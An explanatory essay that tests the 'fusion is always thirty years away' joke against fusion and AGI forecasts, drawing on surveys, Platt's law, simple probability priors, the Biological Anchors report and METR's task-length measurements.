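# The "fusion is always 30 years away" analogy for AGI timelines

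## Where does the fusion comparison come from, and who applies it to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and the heads of several AI companies expect it within a few years. Sceptics often answer by comparing AGI to fusion power, usually with the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Physicists have promised fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s, but it has yet to supply an electricity grid.

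Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. The product weighs slightly less than the original nuclei combined, and the missing mass is released as energy. Fusion powers stars and hydrogen bombs. A power station would have to control the reaction and use its heat to drive a steam turbine. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only under extreme conditions. A star's gravity squeezes its fuel together, but a reactor on Earth needs another way to confine it. The leading design, the ring-shaped tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold fuel at 100 million degrees or more. Physicists can start the reaction but have not yet kept it going long enough and cheaply enough to sell electricity.

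AGI is harder to define. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", according to Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025). OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) cite that definition as one of many and argue that such definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people offering them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. Musser asked researchers about this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. One dates AGI to the first large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), while others think today's systems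 still fall short.

### The joke in print

Serious forecasts of fusion power preceded the joke that it is always 30 years away. In February 1968, *Science News* reported fusion researcher David J. Rose's view that full-scale development could begin within five years and that power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or roughly between 1993 and 2003. Temming revisited the forecast half a century later in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, when optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040. After fifty years of work, even optimists thought fusion power was still more than twenty years away.

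By 1986 people inside the field had noticed the pattern. A panel discussion from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, includes the remark that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". It is the earliest entry in a survey of such statements by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

The familiar wording turns up four years later, in a 1990 issue of *BusinessWeek*, the earliest print source listed in Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*. The physicist Robert L. Park told the magazine that people had been saying it, and that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Nobody knows who told the joke first, but Popik traces its form to an older line about Brazil, the country of the future that always will be. Leaders in fusion tell it too, including Steve Cowley, who repeated it to the American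 broadcaster NPR in 2010, when he was head of the UK's Atomic Energy Authority.

The number of years in the joke varies with the teller, usually between 20 and 50. Turchi (2022) gives a harsher version in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today* written after sixty years in plasma physics. In his version, the promised wait always equals the age of the research programmes, so it was a decade when they had run for a decade and two decades when they had run for two. The arrival date therefore slips by two years for every year that passes, rather than by one as in the ordinary joke, because the remaining wait also grows.

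### Was it true of fusion?

Takeda and colleagues checked this by searching academic databases for phrases such as "years away". They found 45 sources, covering 1985 to 2022, that estimated the wait for fusion power. They separated estimates for the first plant to send power to the grid from estimates for the first commercial plant, and fitted a trend to each group. The middle column below shows their headline figures, which match the trend for the first plant to send power to the grid. The right-hand column adds each wait to its year.

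| Year of forecast | Expected remaining time | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is technically wrong. That conclusion is generous, because between 1992 and 2022 the expected wait shrank by only a year and a half. The expected arrival date slipped by more than 28 years, close to the 30 that the joke implies. Between 2012 and 2022, however, the expected wait fell by one year per calendar year, as it would for a technology that is on schedule.

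The four figures are points on a fitted curve, not averages of what people wrote in those years, so their reliability depends on the curve. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines instead, the expected wait fell by about 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). If expectations had not changed, slopes that large would still appear by chance about one time in five or six. The curved models are statistically significant, and in them the expected wait peaks at 29.2 years in 2006 for a first plant and at 53 years in 2001 for a commercial one. However, the first-plant curve accounts for only a third of the variation between sources.

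Another problem with the data is that about a dozen entries are retellings of the joke or close variants of it. A 2011 book written partly to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away was counted as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that a writer who chooses to repeat a number probably shares the sentiment. That may be so, but it makes the data awkward for testing whether the joke is true, since each retelling counts as evidence for it. The first-plant figures are less affected, because nearly all of these entries concern commercial plants. However, several of the recent first-plant entries simply report the target dates of private fusion companies, which is a different weakness.

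### From fusion to AGI

AI has its own thirty-year joke, known as Platt's law, and people were mentioning AI and fusion together by 2010. That February, a commenter on Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* imagined AI, fusion and holographic storage all arriving at once, "since everything is 20 years away". In *The AGI hype train is running out of steam*, Bennett (2021) grouped AGI with fusion and true driverless cars as things that would not happen soon. Bennett has since added a note saying that the launch of ChatGPT revived the subject.

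The fullest argument is Logan Zoellner's *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. Zoellner describes two unnamed technologies and compares them on three points:

- Scientists fully understand the physical laws that govern fusion. Nobody agrees on the rules that would decide how an AGI would work, or whether it would.
- A blueprint for a fusion reactor exists, and scientists universally agree that it will work. The general view of existing AI designs is that they will not get to AGI however far anyone scales them up.
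- A worldwide consortium is building the reactor with tens of billions of dollars. The largest AI projects cost tens of millions, and people often call them too expensive (a premise that no longer holds).

Zoellner argues that a stranger with only limited information would expect commercial fusion before AGI, and concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further off. Zoellner also gives fusion less than an even chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035, the target date of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France.

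Zoellner's argument is about whether commercial fusion or AGI will come first, and its premises don't involve missed deadlines. It also depends on an unstated premise, that the technology people understand better and fund better will arrive first. The argument gives no date for AGI. If a commercial fusion plant opened in 2035, the argument would provide no reason to doubt that AGI could arrive in 2036.

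Several commenters challenged the unstated premise. One cited Hitler's planned three-metre-gauge railway between European cities, which needed no new technology but which nobody built, whereas people did land on the Moon and do carry smartphones. Another thought the two fields had opposite records, with fusion experts always expecting progress too soon and AI experts often expecting it too late. Zoellner disagreed, arguing that people have predicted machines that think like humans since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century and have been consistently overoptimistic.

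One respondent also disputed the factual premises, denying that experts agree that tokamaks could supply practically useful energy and arguing that ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over the same years. Zoellner answered that something like 99% of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak could release more energy than it consumes. Both can be right, because a reactor could do that and still be useless to a power company.

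One commenter replied that uncontrolled fusion has worked since the first hydrogen bombs, and only controlled fusion has proved hard. The commenter suggested that AGI might be more like the bomb than the reactor, because it sustains itself once somebody achieves it. The same commenter also noted, in Zoellner's favor, that fusion happens naturally in every star, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

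World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?*, an essay from September 2025, builds on that last contrast. It starts with the 20-year version of the joke, calls it harsh but fair to fusion, and applies it to AGI. It then argues that AGI is worse off, because we know that fusion is possible and what makes it difficult, whereas computer scientists cannot agree on what AGI is. The essay compares them to the hero of a Slavic folk tale whom a villain sends to an unknown place to fetch an unknown thing.

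The difference is real, but it is a problem for the sceptic too. Anyone can check whether a fusion plant supplies a grid, so a fusion forecast can be publicly proven wrong. A forecast of AGI can't clearly be late, because there is no agreed test for when AGI has been reached. A company can announce that it has built AGI while a sceptic continues to deny it.

The economist John Quiggin made the comparison in October 2026 in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", but barely argued for it. Most of the post is a 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that accelerating technology would transform human life within decades. The review mainly argues that no exponential trend runs forever and that progress outside computing had become very slow. Six weeks later Quiggin posted the same review again as *The singularity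 and the knife-edge*, without the fusion line. In the new introduction, he leans towards a future in which AI transforms coding and mathematics and leaves much else unchanged, but concedes that "no one can tell for sure".

Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to be "like nuclear fusion", always 5 to 10 years away. Chambers then quotes a passage reporting that timelines have compressed and that the leaders of major AI labs now expect AGI within a few years, which conflicts with the idea of a constant wait.

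### Three claims in one joke

People who tell the joke about AGI can use it to make quite different claims. Sceptics who never mention fusion often make just one of them, which helps to tell the claims apart.

One claim is that AGI forecasters have a bad record. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus makes it about a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. One of the scenario's creators has since moved the date back, and Marcus had called it a work of fiction from the start. NYU makes the same complaint in the full title of *AGI's ETA*, which announces that AGI is delayed again. The piece is a brief notice of what the computer scientist Julian Togelius said in a feature about AGI hype and reality. A list of dated forecasts can test the claim, but one postponed scenario is little evidence for it.

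A second claim is that the problem is harder than it looks. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told an audience in April 2026 that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for 70 years it always has been. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports LeCun's technical argument that language models cannot predict what their actions will do to the world, and that AI needs a new approach that can. This argument is separate from the historical one, because past forecasters' optimism doesn't determine whether language models lack something essential for AGI. Fusion's supporters hear the joke mostly as a claim about difficulty. Rezwan, in the Focus Fusion Society forum post *"Fusion is always 20 years away" joke*, ties it to a "fusion is too hard" frame and complains that it dismisses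 the whole field.

The words "and always will be" add a much stronger claim, that AGI may never come. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) mentions sceptics who think AGI may take decades or centuries, if it arrives at all. The writer Kevin Kelly expects people to get AI, but he uses similar language about the Singularity (the runaway change that Kurzweil predicted), calling it an illusion, "always “near” but never arriving". He expects people to realise one day that it has already happened.

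The history of fusion doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible. Hardly anyone in these arguments doubts that a fusion reactor is physically possible, and World of Weird Things says so explicitly. Seventy years of missed dates show that a possible technology can take much longer than predicted. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible needs a separate argument about minds or machines.

### Always two or three years away

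In a newer variant, the heads of AI companies always say AGI is two or three years away, close enough to justify the next round of spending. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) similarly describes AGI as a dream that moves further into the future each time anyone asks for a timeline.

Public statements partly fit this. In spring 2024, Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2025, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel within three years, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia within five, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). Early the next year, Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". In April 2026, Scienceline reported that Amodei expected AGI in a couple of years. The same month, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said the company was 70 to 80% of the way there and expected the rest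 "within the next couple years", according to Buntz's *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (2026).

Musk's date has passed. The wait Amodei predicted hardly shrank over a year, although "as early as" gives the start of a range and little information about the most likely date. Goertzel's three-year forecast runs to 2027 and Huang's five-year forecast to 2029, so neither has failed yet. Short forecasts can be checked while people still remember who made them, which was seldom true of fusion forecasts.

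OpenAI's September 2026 statement about Astra does not fit the variant, because it cut the expected wait for AGI to roughly zero. Goertzel, who has been using the model, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

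## Has AGI always been thirty years away, and what would follow if it had?

AI forecasters have left a long enough record to check whether AGI has always been thirty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. The database held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

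The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. One common explanation is that a date twenty years off makes the forecaster's work seem important but won't be tested until the forecaster has retired.

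They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

### What was wrong with the data

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how people had reached their predictions, and "expert authority" meant that the predictor had relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction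 and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding of what the data meant.

When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, the share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years varied widely. It was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Across all groups, 36% of predictions clustered in that range, but most fell outside it, including 22% that were for more than 75 years ahead.

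The cluster may also partly reflect who makes public predictions. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to have something exciting to announce. After removing unsuitable entries and adding some missing forecasts, AI Impacts had 65 public predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

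Armstrong and Sotala also argued that newer forecasts seemed to share the flaws of older ones, because the fifteen predictions in their set that had already failed looked much like the full set. But short forecasts fail first: by 2012, a ten-year forecast from 1990 had failed, while a fifty-year forecast from the same year still had decades to run. If newer forecasts were like older ones, the failed forecasts should therefore look shorter than the full set, so the resemblance implies that newer forecasts are different. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this objection, but also reports that forecasts from before and after 2000 look alike when compared directly, so the old failures still count somewhat against newer forecasts.

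### Platt's law

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. In a 1993 speech at a NASA symposium, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", then cited the law. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, suspects that the thirty-year figure was a joke at Vinge's own expense. Vinge later said in the speech that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends four years from now.

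Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, used the law against Open Philanthropy's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which estimated AGI's arrival from the computing needs of brains and evolution. Its median was 2050, exactly thirty years away. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters settle on thirty years because it sounds reasonable, whatever calculation they do first. In his essay, which is an imaginary dialogue, the other side makes the good point that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. If so, the thirty-year gap was a coincidence of the report's publication date.

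Readers on LessWrong then argued about whether the law was true. One drew it as a line across AI Impacts' graph of past predictions and thought it held up well for a half-joking rule. Another noted that the data were thin before 1994, but saw a median prediction of about 35 years after that. A third thought the law was irrelevant because Yudkowsky's main objections would hold without it. That seems right for the essay, whose central argument is that nobody knows how much computing power AGI will need. The law matters more to the fusion comparison, which depends on the predicted wait staying the same.

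### A test for perpetual postponement

A single forecast of thirty years can't show whether the date is slipping. A series of forecasts can, if you plot the remaining time against the year in which each was made. The slope of the line shows what is happening to the arrival date:

- **Slope of 0:** the wait never shrinks, so the arrival date slips by one year every year. This is Platt's law.
- **Slope of −1:** the arrival date is fixed, and the wait shrinks by one year every year.
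- **Slope below −1:** the arrival date is moving closer.
- **Slope of +1:** the wait grows by a year every year, so the date slips by two. This is Turchi's version of the fusion joke.

Takeda and colleagues fitted a trend to fusion forecasts. Its slope was about 0 between 1992 and 2022, and −1 over the last ten of those years.

Public predictions about AI seem to put its arrival a fairly constant number of years away, whenever they are made. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the predicted time remaining. If the predicted arrival date had stayed fixed, the correlation would have been clearly negative. Muehlhauser, judging a similar chart by eye, thought that the median predicted arrival date had become about one year later with each calendar year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because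 anything sooner needs a visible path and anything later feels overconfident.

But most of the predictions come from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to reveal much of a trend, and the few early ones don't fit the law. All six from before 1980 put AGI less than thirty years away, which AI Impacts calculates would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Surveys are better evidence because respondents are asked for a prediction rather than choosing to announce one. In 1973 Donald Michie published a survey of 63 computer scientists, almost all of whom thought human-level computing was more than twenty years away. Forty years later, respondents to the survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) overall gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The most-cited AI scientists among them gave even odds by 2050.

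AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The newest figure here is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a panel questioned in April and May 2026.

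| Year | Respondents | Median arrival | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 63 computer scientists | 2023 | 50 years |
| 2013 | Most-cited AI scientists | 2050 | 37 years |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2026 | Panel of AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years |

Between 2013 and 2022 the forecast wait for AGI stayed roughly constant, consistent with Platt's law, though at nearly forty years rather than thirty. Between 2022 and 2023 it fell from 38 years to 24. If the forecast arrival date had stayed fixed, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years.

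Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 that median was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though the two milestones sound similar. Framing can explain this gap, but AI Impacts asked about both milestones in both years, so it can't explain why both medians moved closer, with full automation moving from 2164 to 2116. A likelier cause is the release of ChatGPT between the surveys.

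The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with the view that forecast dates are steadily moving closer to the present. It is three years later than the 2023 median, and it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% would move the even-odds date to roughly 2057, which is 31 years away and close to the thirty years of Platt's law. This estimate is rough because medians from a group of people don't combine exactly. However, the panel answered a different question from the earlier surveys. It had to predict when most panellists would agree that a commercial system could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047, also on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

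Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, have moved much further, which doesn't fit any version of the thirty-year joke. According to Sarma and colleagues, these forecasters' estimates for AGI have shrunk from 50 years away to five, even on questions that require some robotics.

### Forecasts that moved later

The best-documented changes of mind are those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median forecasts up to January 2026. The first two are rough because his colleague Eli Lifland inferred them from the odds Kokotajlo gave for 2040.

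| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast matched Platt's law in early 2020 and was twenty years shorter by the end of that year. It then stayed at 2027 for two years, so the time remaining fell by one year per year, a slope of −1. During 2025 the forecast date slipped by about three and a half years, which is faster than in Turchi's joke about fusion. Lifland's median also became later in 2025, going from 2031 in April to 2035 in November.

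Newspapers made the slip look bigger than it was. The scenario's title gave the year its authors considered most likely, 2027, rather than their median, the year by which they gave even odds. Several articles compared 2027 with newer medians, although Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. Even so, his median became about two and a half years later over nine months, and he said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

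Both forecasters then reversed direction in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moving their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The AI Futures Project moved the medians slightly earlier again in August. It also clarified that its forecasts now assume developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government slowdown would no longer count as a forecasting error.

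Kokotajlo's forecast is earlier than most in the field, but by less than it used to be. In November 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between him and another researcher, Ege Erdil (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

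None of this looks like people repeating the same number. Their recent errors have also included pessimism, not just the optimism that the joke implies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress. Company leaders had been too optimistic, but only a little. These forecasts were about near-term progress, which is much easier to check than the arrival of AGI.

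### A constant wait can be correct

If Platt's law had held perfectly, every forecast since the 1950s would have put AGI thirty years away. Those forecasts could still have been reasonable, because the correct estimate of the remaining wait sometimes stays the same as time passes.

An atom of promethium-145, a radioactive metal, has a half-life of about 17.7 years. If the atom hasn't decayed after 17.7 years, or even after a century, it still has an even chance of lasting another 17.7, because its chance of decaying doesn't change with age. A physicist who gave the same median for its remaining lifetime every year would be right each time, although the implied date of decay would keep moving later.

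The atom has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of decaying in the next year, if it hasn't decayed yet, is always the same. If AGI had a constant hazard rate and a median wait of thirty years, its chance of arriving within *s* years would be:

1 − 2^(−*s*/30)

That comes to a 2.3% chance of AGI within the next year, 11% within five years and 21% within ten. Someone who sincerely believes that AGI is always thirty years away should give it about a one in five chance of arriving within a decade, which is much higher than sceptics who tell the joke usually have in mind.

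The same formula shows that a long wait is only weak evidence against a thirty-year forecast. If the median wait had been thirty years all along, the chance of AGI failing to arrive in the 33 years since Vinge's speech would be 47%. The chance of no AGI in the 70 years since 1956, when AI research got its name, would be 20%, which is mildly surprising but far from enough to refute the forecast. Forecasts that gave a narrow range of dates, now past, can't be defended this way.

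The analogy with radioactive decay is flawed because research accumulates, while an atom gets no closer to decaying as it ages. A constant hazard makes more sense if AGI depends on an idea that could come to someone at any time. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If AGI mainly requires grind, the wait should shrink as the work gets done, and a constant wait would be a bad sign.

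### What seventy years of waiting implies

The constant-hazard calculation assumes that we know the hazard rate. In reality nobody does, and every year without AGI is some evidence that the rate is low. Suppose that we start out treating all hazard rates as equally plausible. After *t* years of waiting, the chance of arrival within *s* more years is then:

*s* / (*t* + *s*)

After 70 years of work, the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5%. The chance reaches one half when *s* equals *t*, so the median remaining wait is always as long as the wait so far. This is the pattern in Turchi's joke. A sensible person who knew only how long the work had taken so far would make the same forecasts, even though they sound like a record of broken promises.

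The result depends heavily on the starting year. Zoellner traced predictions of thinking machines back to Charles Babbage, and counting from Babbage's designs in the 1830s cuts the chance of AGI within ten years to 5%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin, raises it to 42%. Both choices are defensible, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

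It also behaves absurdly at the beginning. When *t* is zero, it makes arrival certain within any period, however short. Tom Davidson addressed this problem in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort is going into AI research and that AGI hasn't arrived. Instead of treating all hazard rates as equally plausible, Davidson considers how often ambitious research programmes succeed, and settles on a chance of roughly 1 in 300 for the first year. The formula becomes:

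*s* / (299 + *t* + *s*)

| Starting assumption | Next 10 years | Next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, 30-year median | 21% | 50% |
| All hazard rates equally plausible, 70 years elapsed | 12.5% | 30% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, 70 years elapsed | 2.6% | 7.5% |

Besides counting years, Davidson accounted for the growth of AI research. The field uses far more people and computers now than in 1956, so a recent year should count as more than one attempt. With that adjustment, Davidson's central estimate, as of about 2020, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

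The ten-year figures differ by a factor of eight, and none of them reflects what AI systems can do. They are starting points to use before looking at the evidence, which can easily outweigh them. In 1973, after 17 years of AI research, the simple elapsed-time formula would have given a 54% chance of human-level AI by 1993. Almost all of Michie's computer scientists, who had worked with the machines of the day, correctly expected it to take longer.

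## What do forecasters who extrapolate measured trends reply?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends reply that most old AGI predictions were guesses, while theirs start from measurable quantities, such as the computing power used to train AI models. New data arrive every year, so anyone can check whether a trend has held. Such a forecast can still be badly wrong, but critics can identify the wrong number and replace it.

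Extrapolating measured trends to forecast AGI is an older method than the reply suggests. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted the growth of computing power, estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, so Moravec's trend was accurate to within about two years, yet strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms improves, and how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph he could extend for only the first of these.

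### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report put numbers on all three. Its method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and calculated a weighted average. One guess started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains have performed over the course of evolution.
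2. Estimate the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles.
3. Work out when effective compute will reach the requirement.

If AGI needs an amount *R*, the largest training run today uses *C*, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the wait in years is:

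log(*R* / *C*) / log(*g*)

Cotra forecast a wait of about thirty years, which reminded Yudkowsky of Platt's law. By 2022 she had moved her forecast to 2040.

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. The computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year (matching the forecast for the total by coincidence), and better algorithms made each unit of computation 3.0 times as productive each year. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the error.

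Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. Later research found that the pace varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other.

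Correcting the growth rates changes the forecast date a lot. Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. John Crox reran it with figures from the research group Epoch AI and got 2030.

A simplified sum shows why the date is so sensitive. Alexander puts the distance that the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Counting from 2020, at a constant rate of growth:

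| Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year (forecast) | 22 | 2042 |
| 6.8-fold a year (slower algorithmic progress) | 14 | 2034 |
| 10.7-fold a year (observed) | 12 | 2032 |

These dates differ from the published medians because the sum leaves out most of what is in the full models.

The middle row is included because the rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 3.0-fold in Alexander's review. They tested only small models on relatively easy benchmarks, so progress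 on the largest models may well be faster.

The biological guesses mattered much less. Alexander reports that the result barely changes when all of them are dropped except the most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours or days. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by only three years.

Some critics saw the problem early. One blogger complained that Cotra's model depended on parameters she had hardly researched. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and computing prices. The original report gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts.

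Alexander thinks the episode reflects well on forecasting, since correcting one or two numbers gives a date that looks sensible now. This is a generous test, because it compares the date with what many forecasters currently believe, and they rely on much the same data. The forecast's real success was that Cotra predicted roughly how spending on AI and the price of computing would change.

### Measuring what models can do

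Besides compute, forecasters track what models can do. The most widely shared graph of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It shows the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run each model about eight times on every task, time people on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

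Understanding AI gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

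The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest ones and had to estimate times for the rest. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers later judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. By October, METR still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

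In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Its new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

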